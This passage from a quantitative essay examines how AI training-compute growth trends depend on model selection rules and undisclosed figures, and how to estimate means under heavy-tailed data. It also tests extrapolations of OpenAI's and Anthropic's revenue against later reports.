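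Starting the series after AlphaGo also avoids the problem. A later analysis by Epoch AI used 63 top-ten models from 2018 onwards, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, and found growth of 4.2× a year. The middle 80% of its bootstrap slopes ran from 3.7× to 4.6×, and using the top five or top 15 models made no significant difference. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips, the computing power of each chip and the training time for models where it knew all three, and found that the product grew 4.3× a year. Some agreement is expected, because many compute estimates come from the same hardware details.

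### Selecting by record, rank or performance

The strictest selection keeps only record models, those that used more compute than every model before them. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to these models but cautioned against relying on it. Outliers are likely to dominate the trend, and records reflect expensive efforts to advance the state of the art more than the general forces that increase training compute.

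An outlier does extra damage here because later models must exceed it to count as records. The 2022 data contain seven record-setters from 2016 to 2022. Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raises the count to nine, because some models they had overshadowed then count as records. In the paper's table, removing them shortens the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months, but the text puts it at about a year with AlphaGo included, which is another inconsistency. Robust regression can't repair the damage from such outliers, since the overshadowed models never enter the fit.

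A top-ten rule is less fragile because a single giant model takes up only one of the ten places. But the compute needed to qualify can still rise and never fall. If developers switched to smaller models, the new releases would fail to qualify, and the fitted line would continue based on the few that did. A top-ten trend can show that growth in the largest runs has slowed, but it would show almost no change if the models people use became smaller.

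Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. New reinforcement learning methods offered better returns than a bigger initial training run, and OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× a year, the rate for the most compute-intensive models, would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period.

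Both figures can be right because the models with the most compute are not always the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model, did not clearly outperform rivals that used less compute. A top-N trend suits forecasts of the largest training runs, but forecasting capabilities requires the compute of the best-performing models, which grew far more slowly than the top-N trend in this period.

### Compute that nobody discloses

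Selecting models by rank also requires knowing their ranks. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regression omits these eight, so the recent end of the trend depends on the developers that disclose the most.

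When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median. To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute one at a time. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

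Random errors of this size mostly widen the interval around a slope. A shared error that grows over time is worse because it biases the slope itself. Newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so the method tends to overestimate their compute, which is why Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. If such estimates were accurate in 2020 and had drifted steadily to 2.2 times too high by 2026, actual growth of 4.4× a year would look like 5×.

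A bootstrap won't reveal this drift, which will remain even after a robust fit. The 2022 paper multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. That was a reasonable way to allow for independent errors when papers disclosed more. Epoch AI's database page now labels estimates "confident" (accurate to within a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 30).

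### The estimate in late 2026

Epoch AI's current headline figure uses another filter, covering only language models that were among the five largest at release, from 2020 onward. This excludes game-playing systems and most of the period in which language models were catching up with the rest of the field. Epoch AI's November 2026 update kept the growth rate at 5× a year and put the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6×, which compounds to between 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years. For AI models overall since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4× a year.

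Epoch AI's definitions have changed over time, so readers comparing estimates need to check which definition each one uses. One version of its database page defines frontier models as the top five at release, and another as the top ten. The criteria for notable models have changed too. By June 2026, Epoch AI's documentation required either more than 5,000 citations, up from 1,000, or a training cost of at least the higher of $1 million and 1% of the most expensive model's cost. A $500 million run such as xAI's Grok 4 raises that cost threshold to $5 million. A rising threshold excludes more small models from recent years, which could steepen the trend in notable models even if developers' behavior doesn't change.

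Grok 4 is also the largest run that Epoch AI lists as known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and at 5× a year the record should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either the largest runs fell behind the trend, or companies stopped publishing enough to show whether they did.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and acknowledged that disclosing it had a competitive downside. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder,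 said many of the models used much less than 10^26 FLOP.

The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions. In a discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the company's mid-sized Opus 4 models and lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

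The disclosure came a month after Epoch AI's November update, and its effect on the 5× figure is hard to predict. On the mid-2025 list, with Grok 4 added, the fifth-largest language model used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A Claude model between that level and 10^26 would enter the top five on that list and lower the recent end of the trend. A smaller model would not affect the trend, however capable it was, because it would fall outside the top five.

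With median regression, an analyst can use a statement such as "below 10^26" without guessing the exact number, because a point's influence on the fit depends on which side of the line it falls, not on how far away it is. If the line is above 10^26 at a model's release date, a model known to have used less than 10^26 must fall below the line. Least squares needs a specific value, and entering 10^26 for such models would overstate their compute.

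## Estimating a mean when a few observations hold most of the total

A forecaster who needs a total rather than a typical value has to estimate a mean, and the obvious estimate is the sample average. If the true mean is finite, the sample average is unbiased at any sample size. But on heavy-tailed data it approaches the true mean slowly as the sample grows, and until it gets close, most samples give an estimate that is too low.

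### How slowly an average settles

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n. Relative to the mean, it is C ÷ √n, where C is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For a log-normal, as Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou note in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, C² is e^(σ²) − 1. So the number of observations needed for a relative standard error r is:

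n = (e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ r²

At σ = 1, C² is 1.72, and a 10% standard error requires 1.72 ÷ 0.01, or about 170 observations. At σ = 2, C² is 53.6, and the same precision requires about 5,400. At the σ of 1.76 fitted to OpenAI researchers' spending in October 2026, it would require about 2,100.

Even these numbers make the average look a little more reliable than it is, because a standard error implies that the average is equally likely to be too high or too low. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives the skewness of an average of n log-normal values as (e^(σ²) + 2) × √(e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ √n. With 100 observations, that is 0.6 at σ = 1 and 41 at σ = 2. A skewness of 41 means that many averages fall somewhat below the true mean and a few fall far above it.

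Suppose 99 users in 100 spend $1,000 a month and the other spends $100,000. The mean is $1,990. A random sample of 30 users has a 74% chance of including no heavy user, in which case its average is $1,000, about half the true mean. If it includes one heavy user, its average is $4,300. These errors cancel over many samples, but a forecaster usually has only one sample, and its average will probably be too low.

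The log-normal behaves similarly. At σ = 2, the top thirtieth of observations holds 57% of the total, and a sample of 30 has a 36% chance of containing none of that group. The means of such samples average 45% of the true mean.

This affects growth rates as well as levels. If a survey covers 30 users one year and 100 the next, the most likely average rises from $1,000 to $1,990 even if nobody's spending changes. Many AI databases grow every year, so growth rates estimated from them may have the same problem.

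### What the top few hold under a Pareto tail

For a Pareto distribution, the share of the total held by the top fraction p has a simple formula. The top fraction starts at p^(−1/α) times the minimum, and the average above any threshold is α/(α−1) times that threshold. The second factor also appears in the overall mean, so it cancels, leaving:

share held by the top p = p^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, so the top 1% of observations holds 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, of the total. The share is 22% at α = 1.5 and 66% at α = 1.1. The formula applies only if α is above 1.

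The same exponent, α, determines how quickly the average becomes more accurate as the sample size n grows. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − 1/α) rather than 1/√n. At α = 1.2, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data.

Taleb compares distributions by how many observations would make an average as reliable as one from 30 normally distributed values. For a Pareto tail with α = 3, his paper gives 543. For α of about 1.13, which roughly matches the saying that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth, Taleb and colleagues give 10^14. Both numbers look too high. At α = 3 the variance is finite, and calculating directly from it gives 114 observations. At α = 1.13, the shrinkage rate above gives a few million. The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody will ever have data on a few million frontier models.

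### Estimating the tail index

All of this depends on α, which the analyst has to estimate. The usual tool is the Hill estimator, the same formula that Clauset and colleagues apply above each candidate minimum. With k observations in the tail, it is:

α = k ÷ Σ ln(x_i ÷ x_k)

The sum runs over the k largest observations, and x_k is the smallest of them. If the tail is exactly Pareto, any k gives about the same answer, apart from noise; otherwise the answer depends on k. The table shows what the estimator gives on a very large sample from a log-normal distribution with σ = 2, which has a finite mean.

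| Share of data treated as tail | Hill estimate of α | Implied mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.63 | Infinite |
| Top 20% | 0.90 | Infinite |
| Top 10% | 1.06 | Finite |
| Top 1% | 1.48 | Finite |

A forecaster with 30 firms can't use the top 1%, and so is pushed towards the cutoffs that make a finite mean look infinite.

This has already caused a dispute about epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) plotted the Hill estimate against k for 72 historical epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, and concluded that α was below 1. Their fitted model of the tail above 200,000 deaths gives an α of 0.62, but its standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.7, which does not exclude a finite mean.

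Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the data and found an α of only 0.34 with a cutoff of about 33,000 deaths. The estimate kept rising with the cutoff, as it would for log-normal data. A log-normal fit the whole data set well, and it fit significantly better than the power law except among the 21 largest epidemics.

Cirillo and Taleb also used the maximum-to-sum check, which needs no cutoff. They divided the largest observation so far by the running total, recalculating the ratio as each observation was added. If the mean is finite, the ratio eventually falls towards zero, but it did not for the epidemics. However, Corral simulated 72 values from the fitted log-normal, whose mean is finite, and found nearly the same pattern. With so few observations, a ratio that stays high is weak evidence of an infinite mean.

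The check assumes that all observations come from one distribution, so it can fail completely on an AI series pooled across years. If developers release one record model a year and each uses five times as much compute as the last, the newest always accounts for about 80% of the running total. The ratio never falls because of growth, not because of the tail. The check makes sense only for observations from the same period, or for data with the trend removed.

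### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Some newer methods estimate the mean itself but limit how much one extreme value can distort the result. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey the main ones in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

Median-of-means works as its name suggests. Shuffle the observations, split them into k blocks of equal size, average each block, and take the median of the k averages. A freak value can spoil only its own block. Let s be the standard deviation and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. With about 8 × ln(1/δ) blocks, the error stays below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ:

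s × √(32 × ln(1/δ) ÷ n)

The median-of-means guarantee holds for every distribution with a finite variance. For the ordinary average, the corresponding limit is s × √(1 ÷ (δ × n)), which grows much faster as δ shrinks. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 14.9 × s/√n for median-of-means and 31.6 × s/√n for the ordinary average, so median-of-means has a much tighter guarantee. At 99%, the multipliers are 12.1 and 10, and the ordinary average has the tighter guarantee. The two limits are equal at about 99.4% confidence, and few forecasters of AI spending would ask for that much.

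Making the blocks too small can also make the estimate too low. Suppose 3,000 users from the earlier population, in which one in 100 spends $100,000, are split into 100 blocks of 30. About 74 of the blocks will contain no heavy user, so the median block average is $1,000, half the true mean. More data doesn't help if the blocks stay at 30. With blocks of 100, the median block usually contains one heavy user, and in a large sample the estimate is $1,990, which equals the true mean. The ordinary average of the 3,000 users has a standard error of only 9%.

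A refined bound in the survey accounts for this problem by adding a term that grows with skewness and with the number of blocks, k. The term stays small only if k is at most about 2√n divided by the skewness. For 10,000 log-normal observations, that limit is about 32 blocks at σ = 1 and less than one block at σ = 2.

Olivier Catoni's estimator compresses large deviations instead of using blocks. The ordinary average is the value y at which the deviations x_i − y add up to zero. Catoni's method multiplies each deviation by a small constant a, then compresses the result. A positive scaled deviation u becomes ln(1 + u + u²/2), and a negative one becomes −ln(1 − u + u²/2). The estimate is the y at which these compressed deviations add up to zero. A scaled deviation of 0.1 stays almost exactly 0.1, but one of 100 becomes only about 8.5.

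With a suitable a, the error is below s × √(2 × ln(1/δ) ÷ (n − 2 × ln(1/δ))) with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At 99% confidence in a large sample, this bound is about 3.3 times s/√n, not far above the 2.6 for normal data. Catoni's equation gives about $1,950 for the 3,000 users, 30 of them heavy. The estimate is slightly low because the equation compresses the heavy users' deviations most, but it is far closer to the true mean than median-of-means with small blocks.

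Choosing the parameter *a* requires the variance or an upper bound on it, and with heavy-tailed data the variance takes even more observations to estimate than the mean. Even a good guarantee can be wide. If we assume October's σ is known, Catoni's 99% limit for 1,000 users is ±48%.

Both methods also depend on the chosen confidence level. An analyst who wants 95% confidence would use 24 blocks and one who wants 99.9% would use 56, so the two would get different estimates from the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator avoids this dependence if all we know is that the variance is finite.

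If the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, median-of-means still works, but its error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) adapts Catoni's method to the same case. For α = 1.2, even the best estimator again needs about 64 times as much data to halve its worst-case error.

Trimming a fixed share of skewed data leaves a bias that no amount of data removes, whereas the bias of median-of-means vanishes as its blocks grow. (Trimming has the same virtue if the analyst cuts a roughly fixed number of observations, so that the share cut shrinks as the sample grows.)

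### Modelling the tail and capping it

Unlike these estimators, a tail model can account for values that don't appear in the sample, but it requires an assumption about the tail's shape. The analyst averages the observations below a threshold, fits a Pareto-type curve to those above it, and calculates the tail's mean from the curve. The analyst then averages the two means, weighting each by its number of observations.

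If the fitted α is 1 or below, that calculation gives infinity, and the analyst has to impose a ceiling, which for epidemic deaths is the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls with a logarithmic formula that leaves ordinary values almost unchanged but maps the world's population to infinity. They fitted an unbounded tail to the transformed data and converted the result back. The mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, against 13.9 million in the raw data. The overall mean rose from 4.9 to 7 million. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) had earlier applied the same method to war deaths and found that the modelled mean was up to almost three times the sample mean at low thresholds.

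Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, tested how much the estimated mean depends on the ceiling by keeping the same α and varying only how the tail ends. Cirillo and Taleb's formula gave a mean of 25.7 million above the threshold, partly because it concentrates probability just below the ceiling. Cutting the tail off sharply at the world's population gave 17.9 million, and a gradual cutoff that sets in at a hundredth of the population gave 2.6 million. The Black Death, the deadliest epidemic on record, exceeds the lowest of these limits, but too few epidemics have been that large for the data to show much about how the tail ends. Corral concludes that there is no point in calculating such a mean.

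For AI spending the ceiling may be much closer. A log-normal and a Pareto tail starting at the median (with α = 0.71) both fit the median and 90th percentile of OpenAI researchers' daily agent use in October 2026. The table shows the mean each implies under a given daily limit, assuming everyone who would have exceeded the limit uses exactly that amount. The lower half of researchers follows the log-normal in both columns.

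| Daily limit per researcher | Mean with log-normal | Mean with Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| $43,000 | $7,300 | $7,000 |
| $1 million | $11,100 | $21,100 |
| $10 million | $11,400 | $43,400 |
| None | $11,400 | Infinite |

With a limit of $43,000, the choice of tail hardly affects the mean. Doubling the limit, however, would raise the mean by 19% under the log-normal and 30% under the Pareto tail. The forecaster therefore mainly needs to know about budgets and rate limits, which someone at the company can probably provide, rather than the shape of an unseen tail.

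A cap on the total is easier to find but often too loose. If all of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 had served 1,000 researchers, their mean compute use, valued at cost, could not have exceeded $137,000 a day. That limit is too high to help in choosing between the figures in the table.

Chip supply limits how much the largest possible user can consume, and that limit moves with supply. When α is below 1 and the limit is far above typical use, the mean rises roughly in proportion to the limit to the power 1 − α. If the limit grew 2.5× a year along with chip sales, and α stayed at 0.71, the mean would grow about 1.3× a year even if the median stayed the same.

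### Taleb and Ioannidis on forecasting fat tails

In 2020, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo debated the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two statisticians on whether anyone should forecast such quantities at all. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the two sides agreed to post essays simultaneously and then answer each other in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

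*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) compared forecasts with outcomes. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in the month after the state of Georgia reopened, and 896 people died. Ioannidis himself had endorsed an estimate of fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States for the season, but the count was above 116,000 by late June. The paper recommended better data, constant checking of forecasts against outcomes, and attention to the harms of precautions as well as those of the disease.

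Taleb and colleagues replied that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, because a single outcome can't confirm or refute a forecast of a fat-tailed variable. When the tail exponent α is at or below 1, there is no mean to forecast. Their rule of thumb is to treat any variable with α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. They argued that policymakers should look at the tail and act early, since waiting for evidence can be ruinous.

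Ioannidis and colleagues called this a straw man. They wrote that serious modellers forecast a whole distribution, and that one can state the probability that a value falls between two limits even if its mean doesn't exist. They also asked whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and at what price.

They also objected that the 72 epidemics were the most famous ones and that thousands of smaller outbreaks had gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answered that the method is meant to study extremes, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar values of α. I don't think the subsets settle it, because they come from the same selected list. Still, missing small outbreaks would barely affect a tail fitted above 200,000 deaths, so the objection matters mainly for the overall mean of 7 million, which would fall about thirtyfold if 2,000 small outbreaks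 were added. Databases of AI models have the same weakness, because they miss many small models.

A quantity limited by a finite budget has a mean, so the claim that no mean exists is literally false. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, anticipates this objection and argues that a variable with a remote ceiling behaves in practice as if it had none. His argument is stronger the further the ceiling lies above the observed values. It is strong for epidemics, because the world's population is about 50 times the death toll of the deadliest one on record. It is much weaker for daily agent use with a $43,000 limit, which is less than twice October's 90th percentile, but would be strong again if the limit were $10 million.

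AI spending also differs from epidemics in that somebody usually knows the total. A company can read last month's inference bill from its accounts without estimating a mean. Next year's bill is uncertain, and both sides agree that the main danger in forecasting it is that small errors in the growth rate compound into large errors in the level.

The argument from ruin applies least well to AI trends. A cloud provider loses sales if it buys too few chips and may go bankrupt if it buys too many, but these losses are limited and the provider can weigh them against each other. Ioannidis and colleagues' question about price is therefore the right one to ask.

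Their defence of probability statements needs more care, because the probability of exceeding a threshold doesn't show by how much it will be exceeded. Under a Pareto tail with α = 1.2, users whose spending exceeds a threshold spend six times that threshold on average. Capping spending at ten times the threshold reduces that average to 2.8 times the threshold. A forecast that 5% of users will exceed $10,000 a month could be perfectly calibrated and still leave those users' spending uncertain by a factor of two.

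## Extrapolating the revenue of a few dominant AI firms

Sampling is less of a problem for AI firms than for AI users, because two well-known firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, earn most of AI developers' revenue. A forecast of the sector's revenue therefore depends mostly on two short series of figures, many of them from press leaks, and averaging in other firms adds little information.

### Two firms and the rest

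Epoch AI estimated run rates for the two leaders and six Chinese developers as of September 2026, and 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, lists them:

| Developer | Run rate | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 56% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34% |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | 3% |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | 2% |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | 2% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 1% |
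| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 1% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 1% |

The eight firms on the list have a total revenue of $116 billion and a median of $2.1 billion. Multiplying the median by eight gives $17 billion, about a seventh of the total. Multiplying the mean, $14.5 billion, by eight gives the right total, but no firm on the list has revenue close to the mean.

The median firm is also a poor guide to growth. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that Zhipu, one of the two firms in the middle, increased its run rate from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August (凤凰网, *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026). This 22-fold growth added $1.5 billion to the sector's run rate. Anthropic grew only sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026 but added $56 billion.

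Different outlier rules give revenue totals that differ tenfold. A z-score cutoff of 3 can't exclude any firm from a sample of eight. Tukey's upper fence, at $53.5 billion, excludes Anthropic and leaves a total of $51 billion. It keeps OpenAI because OpenAI's own revenue raises the quartile that sets the fence. The MAD rule's cutoff of $8.3 billion excludes both companies and leaves $11 billion, so it removes nine tenths of the revenue to be forecast.

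OpenAI and Anthropic's share of AI revenue depends on how the sector is defined. According to Digital Today, they earn nearly 85% of the revenue of the ten largest "AI-native" companies, which include the coding tool Cursor, the search service Perplexity and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of that revenue is counted twice, because Cursor and Perplexity pay OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. Exponential View, a research group cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI market, without double counting, was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and is now approaching $200 billion. By that definition, the two firms hold between 50% and 60% of the market. The figures for the Chinese firms ByteDance and Alibaba are also narrow, since they mainly cover paid access to models and leave out much of the firms' other AI business.

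### How firm sizes and growth rates are distributed

The economist Robert Axtell reported in 2001 that firm sizes follow Zipf's law, which is a Pareto tail with α close to 1. Under this law, the largest firm is about twice the size of the second and three times the size of the third. If the largest of eight firms has Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue, Zipf's law predicts $22 billion for the third and a 55% share of total revenue for the top two. The third firm actually has $4 billion, and the top two hold 91%. Revenue is therefore even more concentrated among these developers than size is among firms in general, although the list leaves out Google, Microsoft and others that sell AI alongside many other products.

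Company growth rates are also heavy-tailed. In 1996, the physicist H. Eugene Stanley and colleagues found that the growth rates of US manufacturing companies follow a Laplace distribution. On a plot of log frequency against log growth, this distribution forms two straight lines that fall from a central peak, whereas a normal distribution forms a parabola. A growth rate at least four standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 290 cases under a Laplace distribution, compared with once in 16,000 under a normal distribution. Stanley's group also found that growth varies less among large companies than among small ones, so fast growth is even more unusual for a company of Anthropic's size.

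*Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) compared 63,601 consensus forecasts by stock analysts with the sales growth that followed, for firms in 22 major stock indexes. It measured how much analysts revised their forecast for a given year from one year to the next, and how far actual log growth then differed from the revised forecast. If analysts made full use of the news, the revision would not predict this error. When revisions were moderate, larger upward ones were followed by growth further above the forecast, so analysts had reacted too little. Among the most extreme revisions the relationship reversed, a sign of overreaction.

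The paper explains both mistakes with one model, in which a firm's growth is the sum of a persistent part and a temporary shock. The persistent part changes slowly and follows a normal distribution, while the shock follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails. A moderate surprise in growth therefore probably reflects some lasting change, but a huge one is more likely to be a temporary shock, because the persistent part rarely changes that much.

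In a simplified version, the persistent part has a standard deviation of 1, and the temporary shock has a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of cases and 10 in the other 5%. A growth surprise of 2 then implies a persistent change of about 0.98, while a surprise of 6 implies only 0.12. Analysts in the paper's model instead scale every surprise by the same fraction. The fraction that fits best overall is too small for ordinary surprises and too large for extreme ones.

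The data roughly follow this pattern. When a firm's growth was somewhat above its own average, about 30% of the excess carried over to the next year. But in the range of exceptionally high growth, higher growth predicted either no change or a slight decrease in the next year's growth. The heavy tails remained after each firm's growth was rescaled by its usual variability, so they don't come only from mixing stable firms with volatile ones.

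A forecaster applying this to Anthropic should expect slower growth after a record year, but not a fall in revenue. The temporary shock in the model is to growth, so a firm that has tripled its revenue keeps that gain when the shock fades. The size of the slowdown is less certain, because the study covers established listed companies, few of which have ever grown tenfold in a year.

### Testing the February 2026 projection

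In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, starting when each first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's had grown 3.4× a year (90% interval 3.3× to 3.6×) and Anthropic's 10× (8× to 12×). The extrapolated trends crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion. When the fit allowed a change of slope, Anthropic's growth since July 2025 was 7× a year, and the crossing moved to December. The evidence favoured this slowdown by about seven to one.

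Anthropic ended 2025 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion. Growth of 7× a year would have raised it to about $28 billion by the end of July 2026, and growth of 10× to about $34 billion. Even 12× a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would have raised it to $38 billion. The reported figure was $65 billion, an annual pace of about 30×. Epoch AI had warned that its intervals covered only statistical noise and were not a full forecast of revenue.

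The OpenAI line was much more accurate. Annual growth of 3.4× from $20 billion at the start of the year implies $41 billion by the end of July and $50 billion by the end of September. Press reports put OpenAI above $40 billion in August and at almost $50 billion in September.

The crossing came early because Anthropic's growth sped up. You and Bye report that Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter, to at least $27 billion, and that the two firms' combined run rate was around $55 billion by the end of the quarter. They must have drawn level around then, at less than $30 billion each and about four months before the projected date. The actual date was within Epoch AI's 90% interval of February 2026 to April 2027.

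Robust regression would not have prevented the forecast error, because the growth rate changed after the data ended. The exponential fit explained 98% of the variation in the log of Anthropic's run rate, so there were no outliers to downweight and every method would have given nearly the same slope.

Insiders' forecasts were less accurate than extrapolating the trend. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025) reported that Anthropic's targets for the end of 2026 were $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case. Anthropic passed both within about three months. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for growth of 2.2×. In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". That view was reasonable given those plans, but it turned out to be too cautious about Anthropic.

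A forecaster of the sector also has to choose between extrapolating each firm's revenue separately and extrapolating their combined revenue. The choice hardly matters for July, when the separate extrapolations add up to $75 billion and extending the combined 2025 growth of 4.7× gives $74 billion, against an actual $105 billion. Over two years, the separate extrapolations reach $1.13 trillion and the combined one $660 billion. The separate extrapolations give a higher total because the faster-growing firm makes up more and more of it, which raises the total's growth rate towards 10×. You and Bye prefer the combined figure because some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, which can't continue once Anthropic is ahead.

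### The slowdown after July

Anthropic's stock market listing brought better data. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, $16.96 billion for the third and $33.24 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first quarter. Revenue grew by 145% from the previous quarter in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, so annualized growth fell from about 36× to 4.6×.

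Growth within the third quarter may have been slower still. If the July run rate was simply July's revenue times twelve, July brought in $5.4 billion, leaving $11.5 billion for August and September. That would imply steady growth of about 4% a month and a September run rate of about $71 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $74 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, while an attendee at an investor meeting said the company expected the run rate to reach $110 billion by the end of the year. Reaching that from $74 billion would require repeating the third quarter's growth.

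OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for a time. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article's sources blame the weak reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. In October, OpenAI still expected $70 billion by year-end (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*).

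| Run rate | End of July | End of September | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at 10× a year | $34 billion | $51 billion | $90 billion (December) |
| Anthropic at 7× a year | $28 billion | $39 billion | $63 billion (December) |
| Anthropic, reported or estimated | $65 billion | $71–74 billion | $110 billion (company's expectation for December) |
| OpenAI at 3.4× a year | $41 billion | $50 billion | $61 billion (November) |
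| OpenAI, reported | Over $40 billion (August) | Almost $50 billion | $50 billion (November) |

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on when someone checks it. In July, the 10× line was too low by almost half and the 3.4× line was nearly exact. By December, the 10× line may be close and the 3.4× line much too high.

A dominant firm's growth can change quickly partly because spending among its customers is also heavy-tailed. Anthropic's filing lists more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, more than 1,900 that brought in at least $1 million, and around 250 that brought in at least $10 million. These counts imply a tail index of about 0.8 between the first two thresholds and 0.9 between the last two. At an index below 1, each tenfold band of customers brings in more money than the band below it, so a few very large accounts can strongly affect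 the firm's total revenue. Business Standard reports that two significant customers, Meta and Microsoft, have been using their own AI tools more.

### The $70 billion run rate that was $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The company's own figure for September, which emerged nine days later, was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

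According to Business Today, investors believed that OpenAI's revenue had reached $40 billion in August. When the company told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they mistakenly applied that growth to the $40 billion and got $68 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the $40 billion was already a "grossed up" figure, which investors had raised to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

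Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they count sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) uses the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider. Anthropic uses gross accounting, which counts all $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI uses net accounting, which counts only the part the developer keeps as revenue. The choice depends on whether the developer is the principal, meaning that it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service, or an agent in someone else's sale.

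The choice between gross and net accounting seems to make only a modest difference for Anthropic. Reuters calculates that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half its revenue in 2025. If that share held, net accounting would lower its July run rate by 8%, from $65 billion to $60 billion, and would have delayed the date it overtook OpenAI by only a few weeks. Excluding cloud sales altogether would lower the run rate to about $32 billion, below OpenAI's. The percentage gap between gross and net revenue distorts a growth rate only if it changes, for example as customers move to cloud platforms.

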